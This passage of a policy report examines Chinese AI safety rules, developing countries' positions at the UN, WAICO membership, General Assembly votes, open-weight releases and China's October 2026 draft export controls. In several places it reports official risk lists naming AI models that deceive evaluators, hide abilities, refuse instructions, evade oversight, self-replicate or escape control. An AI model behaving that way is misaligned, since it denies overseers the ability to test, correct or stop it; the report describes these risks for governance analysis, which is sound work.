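China has binding AI rules, and they are stricter than American ones in some respects. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess their services, but mainly to keep out politically sensitive content, according to Singer and colleagues. The first national standards on AI security, published in 2025, concentrated on current harms rather than frontier risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it.

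None of this specifies what must happen if a model has a dangerous capability. A Chinese company could break the law by releasing a chatbot that discusses forbidden political topics, but there is no sign of a rule requiring it to stop training a model that deceives its evaluators. Zhou Hui has proposed giving the central government explicit power to suspend extremely dangerous AI, which suggests that it does not clearly have that power yet.

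Testing is also patchy. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of the research academy that helped draft version 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This would be serious oversight if it covered catastrophic capabilities. But an official from the regulator's technology centre says in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails, so part of the system evidently does not exist yet.

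More binding rules may come. Kendra Schaefer notes in DigiChina's collection that in July 2026 Xi called for new AI laws, technical systems to monitor risk, and emergency response mechanisms. If one of those laws included the framework's description of deception and escape and required a response to them, it would be the biggest step yet towards the scientists' position.

#### Company commitments

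Chinese companies' commitments cover more of the red lines than the law does, but nobody enforces them. Companies renewed their December 2024 commitments in July 2025 under the new Association's name. According to AI Frontiers, the renewed version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks.

Counting the companies that publish safety tests is a simple way to check whether companies take this seriously. Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. A developer needed only one report with one release to count.

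Some leading figures now talk more openly about human-level AI. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre that Fu Ying leads, points out that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed it in public and stressed safety evaluation. Tang had already signed the Venice statement in 2024. Liang's remarks are more significant because DeepSeek has signed none of the scientists' texts and did not join the renewed commitments.

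### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 gave safety advocates in China more support than anything a senior leader had said before. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany, writes in a DigiChina collection that she believes it contained his first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but only as a risk of future technologies in general. In Shanghai he also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks and the need for early warning. Xiaomeng Lu observes in the same collection that leaders' speeches used to leave safety until the end or mention it in a brief list.

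Arcesati is still not convinced that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, described human control as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. That is a reasonable concern, but different from the concern that a model might resist being shut down. The one hint she sees that Xi might have such models in mind is the word "inherent", which may refer to flaws in how a model is built.

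The September framework at least partly supports that reading. It lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as inherent risks, and states that poor alignment during training can leave a model without a reliable grasp of safety rules. So by September, people working under the regulator were using Xi's term for a category that includes the problem Arcesati doubted leaders had in mind. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, had argued in July that Xi's terms overlapped with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse.

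But the framework also lists invented facts, biased data, leaked personal information and being cut off from foreign chips by export controls as inherent risks. An official who repeats Xi's phrase could therefore be thinking mostly about American sanctions. The framework shows that some people in the Chinese state understand the alignment problem and have put it in writing, but not how much Xi himself cares about it.

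#### The interviews and the later documents

Alvin Wang Graylin's interviews at the Shanghai conference are the best evidence against taking the new language at face value. He was told that regulators mostly mean information control by "safety", and he found that developers treated safety as a compliance duty rather than a research priority and already considered the existing rules burdensome. Graylin and colleagues report that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities", although some safety institutions were starting to pay attention to it.

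Other observers had found much the same. In May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described a Chinese industry preoccupied with chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and registering models with the authorities. Triolo was more hopeful, but much of his report was about research institutes, where one would expect people to care about safety.

The regulator's September statements came about two months after these interviews. The attack on Hugging Face became public shortly after the conference, and both Wang and the drafters of the framework described incidents of that kind. Officials who had considered loss of control speculative in July had a concrete case by September. Graylin's account of what the regulators say about loss of control is therefore probably out of date.

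His account of what they do may still be right. A regulator can warn the public about runaway agents while spending most of its time on political content, and the binding rules suggest that it does. His finding that biology gets little attention also fits Wang's brief, indirect treatment of it. But he thought proposals about biological misuse had a better chance in Beijing than proposals about loss of control, and so far officials have said more about loss of control.

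The companies have shown only a few signs of change since July. The September and October headlines of AI Safety in China mention a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model and efforts by Kimi's makers to curb cyberattacks. These measures are more substantial than signing a pledge, but they don't yet amount to a shift across the industry.

Chinese officials are also more confident than the IDAIS scientists that AI can be governed. They largely see it as "a powerful but governable technology", in the words of CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That view tends to favor monitoring, grading and emergency plans over a ban, which makes most sense when you doubt that you can manage the technology at all. This may explain why the official texts have adopted the scientists' list of dangers much more readily than their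 remedy.

### What China tells developing states

China does use some of this risk language with developing countries. Xi warned about loss of control in the same speech in which he offered them 5,000 training places, while leaders and ministers from several of them were in Shanghai. But the warnings are much more general in the texts China writes mainly for developing states than in those it writes for its own companies or for foreign safety institutes.

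| Text | Main audience | Severe risk in the text | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association's founding document, February 2025 | Foreign AI safety institutes | Early-warning thresholds for catastrophic or existential risks | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Governments, especially in the Global South | Risk testing, "security and controllability" | None |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Member states | AI risks in general | None |
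| Xi's speech, July 2026 | China and foreign governments together | Inherent and secondary risks, loss of control | None |
| Wang Lihong's warning, September 2026 | Chinese press | Extreme loss of control, cyberattacks | None |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Chinese companies and regulators | Self-improvement, deception, escape, cyberattacks | Voluntary guidance |

Beijing also tends to discuss the two subjects in different forums. When China and Britain held their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in May 2025, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side. At about the same time, the UN Group of Friends that China runs with Zambia held its second meeting, which again emphasized capacity building (AI Safety in China covered both). The Association, which has the most explicit language on thresholds, mostly deals with other countries' AI safety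 institutes, and few developing states have one.

This may reflect the audience rather than an attempt at concealment. Governments in poorer countries ask for training and computing power, so Chinese diplomats talk about those. Version 3.0 of the framework is public and has a complete English translation. When Guo dodged the question about biological weapons, he did say that a few countries or companies could not solve AI's problems by themselves. He said all countries should take part through the UN, a principle that would give Zambia as much right as Britain to discuss catastrophic risk.

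The two sets of texts also show signs of converging. In version 3.0, TC260 names WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety governance, including the alignment of rules and technical standards. The next principle, on preventing loss of control, calls for international consensus. The drafters did not give WAICO a role in building that consensus, but doing so would be a small change. When Li Yangchun explained the framework, he also mentioned support for the Global South's AI capacity, but did not suggest that it would include tests for dangerous behaviour.

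Both sets do share one complaint. In the 2023 Initiative, which it addressed to the world, China objected to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, and the framework uses nearly the same words to describe a safety risk at home. A developing country that took its idea of AI safety from Chinese documents would therefore learn that being denied technology is a safety problem, but would find it much harder to learn when a model becomes too dangerous to build. None of these texts asks developing states to support a limit on any specific capability, so their governments have not yet had to accept or reject one.

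## What developing states ask for and whether they follow China

Developing countries have told the UN that they want money, technology, trained people and a part in writing the rules for AI. Very little of what they ask for concerns catastrophic risk. China offers many of the things they want, so their speeches can sound like China's, and votes are a better test of whether they follow it. When the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, China abstained, and only one of the countries now known to have joined WAICO abstained with it.

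### Three statements from the Group of 77

Uruguay chairs the G77 in 2026, so its diplomats spoke for the group and China at each stage of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva that July. These joint statements have to be acceptable to more than 130 governments. A subject may be missing from them because members disagree about it or because nobody raised it.

At the first consultations, in New York on 13 January, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for financing, capacity building and technology transfer, mainly from developed countries. It also wanted governments' priorities to stay at the centre of whatever the Dialogue produced. On safety, it said AI should be people-centred, reliable, explainable and ethical, among other qualities, but none of these sets a point at which a developer would have to stop.

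The Group of 77's April comments on a draft programme are the most revealing of the three statements because they list what the group thought was missing. It wanted more on the UN's development goals, financing (including a proposed Global Fund on AI), the energy and water that data centres use, minerals from the Global South, jobs, and the accountability of technology companies. It also asked the organisers not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are small.

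Dangerous capabilities were not on the list, but their omission proves less than it seems to. The group supported the draft programme overall, and the programme reflected all the topics in the Dialogue's mandate, including safe AI and human oversight. The group also asked for more time with the scientists on the UN's AI panel.

In its April list, the G77 asked for the Dialogue to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to build and benefit from AI. China had used the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative, but it probably borrowed the wording from the G77, which has objected to coercive measures in these terms for decades, mostly over sanctions on members such as Cuba. This shared language helps explain why Chinese texts on AI are well received at the UN.

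The July statement, which Uruguay delivered at the Dialogue itself, is the fullest. For the Group of 77, AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". It made four requests:

1. Make capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation, and extend it from training courses to universities, research centres and regulators.
2. Set up voluntary financing to pay for it.
3. Use the Dialogue to connect policy discussions with projects, partners and expertise.
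4. Coordinate the UN's various AI bodies more closely.

Human oversight appears in this statement for the first time, alongside transparency, accountability and safeguards against bias. The group called all of these essential but added that they "must be accompanied by concrete support". Human oversight is a broad term that covers even a bank employee reviewing loan decisions made by software. The group did not connect it with systems that might resist correction. None of the three statements mentions red lines, catastrophic risk, biological weapons or loss of control.

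The omission is more striking in July than in earlier months because the UN's scientific panel had published its preliminary report the week before. The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The more than 130 governments in the G77 agreed instead to cite the report for its finding that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and expertise.

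The group also said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. An agreement to stop developers from building a dangerous model would not count towards success on that measure.

### The South Centre's seven requests

The South Centre is a Geneva research organization that belongs to developing-country governments. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens with almost the same sentence about AI being a development issue as the G77's statement, and most of its seven requests are similar too. The Centre wants the Global Fund, more partnerships among developing countries, and mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology. It adds that countries should treat their national data as a sovereign resource, and that open-source AI would help them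 avoid dependence on one supplier.

Its last two requests matter more for limits, and they have opposite effects. The sixth is for "interoperability, not uniformity" in AI regulation, so that each country can keep rules that suit its conditions. This is sensible for most subjects, since Kenya and Brazil do not need the same privacy law, but it works badly for catastrophic thresholds. If one country permits a model that can help people make a pathogen, strict rules elsewhere will not protect anyone from the pathogen.

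The seventh request is that developing countries help set "AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". The Centre also wants them to have institutions that can test, evaluate and verify AI systems. A country with such an institution could check a developer's claims itself, as importing states would have to do under the scientists' proposals for audits and market access. However, the Centre wants testing to help countries direct AI towards sustainable development, and it does not mention dangerous capabilities.

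### The first Global Dialogue

The Geneva meeting was large for one with no power to negotiate. The UN's *FAQ* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The UN's count is probably safer, since it organised the meeting. All 193 UN members had a seat, and by that count roughly thirty did not attend.

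In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, up from five four years earlier (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026)). More delegations raised AI than climate change. In summing up, the Assembly's president mentioned risks only in general terms but said specifically that AI governance must address the needs of developing countries and prevent a new divide.

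#### Who ranked safety first

The Dialogue's organisers had received 1,532 written submissions. In a press release on the opening day, ITU, which helped run the secretariat, reported that governments were "the only stakeholder group to place capacity-building first" and that most other groups ranked safety first. This finding has been widely repeated, and it is a large part of the case that capacity building and safety are pursued separately.

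ITU's claim is a little weaker than Brookings's version, in which nearly every other group did so. ITU published no scores, so safety may have come a close second among governments. It also did not separate rich governments from poor ones or define safety, which in Geneva often meant protecting children from chatbots and sexual images.

The total of 1,532 submissions is also limited as evidence about states. The UN has 193 members, so even if every government had sent one submission, governments would account for only about an eighth of the total. The rest came from organizations and individuals who cared enough about AI governance to write to the UN. The split between governments and everyone else is probably real, but it does not show that developing countries' governments are indifferent to severe risk.

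#### What the co-chairs concluded

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue and wrote its summary, which governments did not negotiate. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access;
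- gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
- everyone involved must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life;
- no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes for discussion but did not become one of the four areas of convergence. The co-chairs came closest to it with a call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" under the last area. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas includes such a ban.

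The discussion on bridging AI divides, another of the four themes, produced one idea that connects capacity building with limits. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab in Goa, said that "one of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity". ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* adds that developing countries need help with evaluating models, setting standards for what they buy, and reporting incidents. Such training would serve both aims, because an official who has learned to test a model for dangerous abilities can also ask what should happen when a model fails the test.

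In the UN's transcript of the session on safe AI, a speaker cited the scientific panel's assessment that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international talks on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Governments with no policy of their own may be the most likely to adopt someone else's, and China, the EU and the UN are all obvious candidates to supply one.

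The UN calls the Dialogue an annual event, but only the second meeting has been scheduled so far, for 3–4 May 2027 in New York. Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair that meeting with South Korea.

### Whether they vote with China

#### Two resolutions with the same sponsors

Co-sponsorship of UN resolutions is a poor guide to which states follow China, because American and Chinese resolutions on AI have both drawn wide support. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The British newspaper Morning Star reported 123 co-sponsors, including China. China's own resolution on capacity building, 78/311, had more than 140 co-sponsors that July.

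Since the UN has only 193 members, at least 70 governments must have sponsored both texts, and the true figure is surely much higher. Most developing countries saw no need to choose. China's list of sponsors was slightly longer, perhaps partly because of its diplomats' efforts and perhaps also because poorer countries give up nothing by supporting a resolution about helping them build AI skills.

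#### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Recorded votes are more informative, and the best-known ones concern weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to adopt resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. China and ten other states abstained. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on these weapons and report back.

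Of the 37 countries that SESEC lists as WAICO members, only Iran abstained with China. Russia and Belarus voted against, and every other future member that took part voted in favour. India, which is not on the list, also voted against, which put it further from the majority than China.

The Assembly adopted another resolution on the subject a year later by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives a similar total for one of these votes. Some developing countries have led on the issue. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023.

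These majorities have not yet produced one. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November 2026 to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition had weakened the text. The United States and other arms producers also resisted, according to CNA. The agreement left open whether the regulations would be legally binding.

In autumn 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a draft resolution about the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. According to the UN's account of the session, 118 states voted in favour and 9 against. The nine included Russia, France, Israel, North Korea and three developing countries without nuclear weapons: Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa did not vote against the draft. The difference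 between Russia and China shows that WAICO's two most powerful members do not always agree about military AI.

| Date | Subject | Result | Notable positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons (78/241) | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | China and Iran abstained; Russia, Belarus and India against |
| March 2024 | Safe AI for development, US draft | Adopted without a vote | China co-sponsored |
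| July 2024 | AI capacity building, Chinese draft (78/311) | Adopted without a vote | More than 140 co-sponsors |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | Russia, Belarus and North Korea against |
| Autumn 2025 | AI in nuclear command, committee vote | 118 for, 9 against | Russia, France and Argentina against |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel on AI | 117 for, 2 against | United States against |
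| November 2026 | Civilian AI governance, Russian draft, committee vote | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining | Mexico for, Zambia abstained, Paraguay against |

#### Why weapons votes are only partial evidence

States that broke with China over weapons may not do so over civilian AI. Few developing countries make autonomous weapons and many fear facing them, so a ban would protect them while mostly restricting other states. But a rule that delayed the release of powerful civilian models could make them wait for technology they want.

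China's influence also differs between civilian AI and weapons. It has promised its partners training and technology for civilian AI, and governments that rely on this help may hesitate to vote against China, but the offer does not depend on how they vote on weapons. The 2023 vote took place two and a half years before WAICO existed, so it cannot show whether membership changes how a state behaves.

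Voting yes also committed governments to little, since resolution 78/241 asked for their views and did not require them to give up any weapons. Even so, states that took their positions from Beijing would have abstained, and almost none of these states did.

#### A recorded vote on civilian AI

Governments usually adopt resolutions on civilian AI by consensus, which hides their differences. One difference became visible in February 2026, when the United States objected to the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI's impacts and risks. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2 (AP, 2026). This is modest evidence that many developing countries want independent scrutiny of AI risk, though they may equally have wanted a free source of expertise.

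The more revealing vote came on 25 November 2026, in the General Assembly's economic committee. Russia had drafted a resolution on civilian AI with themes that should have appealed to the G77. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, it stated that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or companies and called for wider access for developing countries. It passed by only 79 votes to 57. Sputnik reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. The full Assembly is due to vote on the resolution in December.

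Seventy-nine votes is a poor result for a text like this. Even if every vote except Russia's had come from the G77, more than fifty of the group's members would not have supported it. The same committee approved a draft on trade and development that day by 134 votes to 3, so developing countries can still vote as a bloc.

Zambia co-chairs China's Group of Friends on AI capacity building and signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. It said it abstained because developing countries had no secured resources for taking part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Cuba, another WAICO member, called for a meaningful role for developing countries in AI. Paraguay voted against the draft, while Mexico voted for it but asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

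Little can be learned about catastrophic risk limits from the vote, because accounts of the draft do not mention them. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the EU complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. Russia is also far less popular at the UN than China, so a Chinese draft might well have done better. But the result shows that a great power cannot unite the G77 behind it just by calling for equal access.

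### Different kinds of developing state

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, reaches much the same conclusion about the bloc. It sorts developing countries by what they can do with AI and what they want from its governance. Ability covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. Cai and Guan give ability more weight than ideology because a government can only choose among policies it can carry out. This gives four types of state, and WAICO has members from each.

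| Type | What it wants | Examples from Cai and Guan | Similar states in WAICO | Similar states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | AI that serves development goals | Most African Union members | Kenya, Ethiopia, Zambia | Nigeria, Egypt |
| Rule-balancing | Outside rules for safety and compliance, suited to local conditions | Southeast Asian states | Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam | Singapore, Thailand |
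| Sovereignty-shaping | Technology and rules of its own | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Brazil | India, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | A place in regional and international bodies | Pacific and Caribbean islands | Dominica | Fiji |

Cai and Guan doubt that these countries will form a "third pole" beside the great powers any time soon. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues: affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages, and AI for public services. Their list does not include limits on dangerous capabilities. Their doubts are more convincing because a Chinese university presented them at the conference where China launched WAICO, and it had every reason to describe the Global South as united.

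Cai and Guan do not discuss this, but the types would probably react differently to a proposed catastrophic threshold. A rule-balancing state might accept one that its main trading partners already applied. An island state might accept one from the UN, while India or Brazil would want to help write it. A development-first government would first ask whether it would lose access to anything. A single Chinese offer probably could not address all of these concerns.

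#### Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia

Three of WAICO's larger members already have AI policies that draw little from China's. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that grades AI systems by risk and bans some uses, an approach much closer to the EU's than to China's. The bill then went to the lower house. The bans cover uses such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour, and would not stop a developer from training a model with dangerous abilities.

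Kenya has the closest ties to Western work on AI safety. It was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The network included the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. Brookings notes that France also brought Kenya into the AI discussions at the 2026 G7 summit, along with Brazil, India, Egypt and South Korea. Kenya joined WAICO in July 2026. It evidently wants to take part in every international discussion of AI, which is a reasonable policy for a country that builds no frontier models.

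Indonesia has shown that a developing country can restrict a powerful company's AI without waiting for a coalition. In January 2026 it blocked Grok, the chatbot made by the American company xAI, after people used it to create sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia did the same within days. Both countries later restored access and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Their action illustrates what such states find urgent. The blocks came after the harm, dealt with how people used the system, and had no effect on what xAI could train.

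#### India

India, a large developing country outside China's organization, mostly does not take a stricter line. Its national guidelines of November 2025 rely largely on existing law and put innovation ahead of restraint. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit held in a developing country in the global series that began in Britain in 2023. The name reflected a change of focus from the British summit, which was about safety. India's closing declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, was mainly about spreading AI's benefits.

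Companies also agreed there to the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to the *Submission to the UN call for written input* by the Global Center on AI Governance, a research group that works on AI in Africa, these aim to produce more evidence on how people in the Global South use frontier AI and how well safety tests work in their conditions. This could matter for thresholds because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili or Hindi, and a test that covers only English would miss that. But the commitments do not oblige a company to hold back a model that does badly.

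India is the most prominent state to stay out of WAICO and keeps its distance from China, yet it shares the priorities of the states that joined. This weakens both of the simpler explanations of China's influence. If joining WAICO made states laxer, India should be stricter than the members. The shared priorities probably come from being a developing country with an AI industry to build.

### Developing states that have backed thresholds

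Some developing countries have nevertheless gone well beyond the G77's statements. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among them. The ministers said these risks might include AI helping terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and AI evading human oversight, including by replicating without permission. Both resemble items on the list scientists drew up in Beijing two months earlier.

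Kenya and Indonesia, two of WAICO's founding members, endorsed the idea of shared catastrophic thresholds in the ministers' statement. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. The declaration from the British summit the year before, which Brazil and China both signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention thresholds.

The governments at Seoul promised only to look for thresholds. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it ended without agreed thresholds. A government that signed at a summit run by Britain and South Korea may also take a different position in a group that includes China. Seven of the eight countries, all but Mexico, belong to the G77, whose 2026 statements contain nothing similar. Either these governments did not press the point or other members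 would not accept it.

Campaigners in developing countries also call for red lines, but usually not ones aimed at catastrophic risk. Before the Geneva meeting, two networks of Southern civil society groups called for a global moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) lists their examples: remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The groups also want developers to follow the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it. That principle could justify strict limits on frontier models, although the groups apply it mainly to labour, the environment and democracy.

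António Guterres took a similar position in Geneva, where he called for red lines and began with human rights, according to the UN's text of his speech. A coalition that started from such red lines would be awkward for Beijing, because a ban on biometric surveillance would hurt Chinese companies, which are among the largest exporters of the technology. China would find it easier to support a ban on AI that helps terrorists make pathogens.

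## Open models and technology access against limits on release

China's most attractive offer to developing countries is its free open-weight models, but a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the trained parameters). A strict limit on releasing dangerous models would therefore restrict what China can offer, and would restrict it more as Chinese models improve.

### What China gains from open weights

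Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* sums up China's pitch as "the open, cooperative partner", in implicit contrast to the United States. Open weights make that pitch believable. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade ago. The bank's loans take a long time to arrange, but many countries already use China's models. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen.

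Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the standards and rules that come with them. He may be too optimistic, since Lawfare finds that adopters deliberately hedge between suppliers. But if he is right, China could pass on strict safety rules this way as easily as lax ones.

Open weights also help China at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, which he said put it two years behind. Publishing a model lets developers elsewhere improve it for free and Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to it. Ministries, banks and the army can run it offline, so no supplier can cut them off. Li Zixuan of Z.ai says American customers don't trust a Chinese company's online service, so the company has to release open models to enter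 that market.

China would keep most of the domestic benefits of open models if release were limited, because developers could share their weights privately with a ministry or a chipmaker. Foreign users, however, depend on publication. A software firm in Jakarta can now download the best Chinese model without the permission it would need under a release limit.

### How officials, scholars and companies weigh the risk

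Beijing does not seem to have decided how much risk it will accept. A speaker on the Trivium China Podcast said the state is balancing the competitiveness of Chinese models, the danger of cyberattacks and "controllability". Xi has not ruled out restricting releases. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, points out that the phrase he used in Shanghai, "open source and openness", is an old slogan about sharing technology in general. It does not guarantee that the best models will stay open.

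In early July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang add that officials suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. This suggests the officials worried at least partly about losing valuable technology to rivals, which is a different concern from the misuse of a published model.

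Yet about three weeks later Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which Tsinghua CISS calls the world's largest open-weight model. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from this and earlier releases that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. Officials may instead have had doubts but no agreed procedure for stopping a release.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that open models are not much cause for worry, because few people have the computing power to run the largest ones at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has that power, has stronger models of its own. This argument is reasonable for attacks that need scale but weak for biological weapons, where a small group might need only one copy of the model.

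Some Chinese scholars want tighter rules. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

1. Developers of basic open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
2. Developers of frontier open-source technology would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
3. Technology central to national security would stay closed, or open only within strictly controlled limits.

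Huang Li, whose research has support from a national social science fund, goes further and would tie the rule to specific capabilities. Huang proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone work out how to synthesize the components of biological or chemical weapons. The list would in effect set a catastrophic risk threshold for release, but it is a scholar's proposal and not government policy.

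#### Staged and closed releases

Z.ai has come closest to applying such a threshold itself. In August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

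Such a delay gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards and defenders time to fix flaws the model has already found. It helps much less with flaws that nobody has looked for yet, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model to search any software for as long as they like.

Other Chinese developers keep models closed for business reasons. ByteDance does not publish the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max but publishes the weights of most Qwen models. At Moonshot, researchers favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Closing a model to make money also prevents criminals from downloading it, so commercial pressure could reduce the supply of open Chinese models before any safety rule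 does.

On 30 September, Concordia AI published an analysis headlined "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" A month later, after the government had released its draft export controls, Concordia said in a headline that the controls were not the end of open weights.

### The October 2026 export-control draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad.

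The ministry's answers to reporters explain how the controls would work, as does *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster.

| Export | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category | Ban, whatever the model's size |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban |
| Advanced agents made for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
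| Models trained on "important data" | Licence |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Licence |
| A restricted model running on a foreign customer's machines | Licence |
| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | No control |
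| Foreign use of a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | No control |

The ban on malicious-code technology is the closest China has come to a binding rule about a catastrophic capability. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said such technology could endanger "humanity's common security" if non-state groups obtained it, and linked the ban to keeping AI under human control. But a Chinese company could still build the technology and use it inside China. In terms of the five senses of strictness, the ban carries a strict consequence but applies at a late stage.

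The treatment of open source is odd if the aim is to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A company needs a licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but approval to publish the same model worldwide is almost automatic. Once published, the model is in the public domain and outside the controls. The ministries may reserve bans for the cases they fear most, since banned technology cannot be licensed. But the model ban that 玉渊谭天 describes depends on the training data, so it would not clearly cover a model that learned to help with pathogens from public scientific papers.

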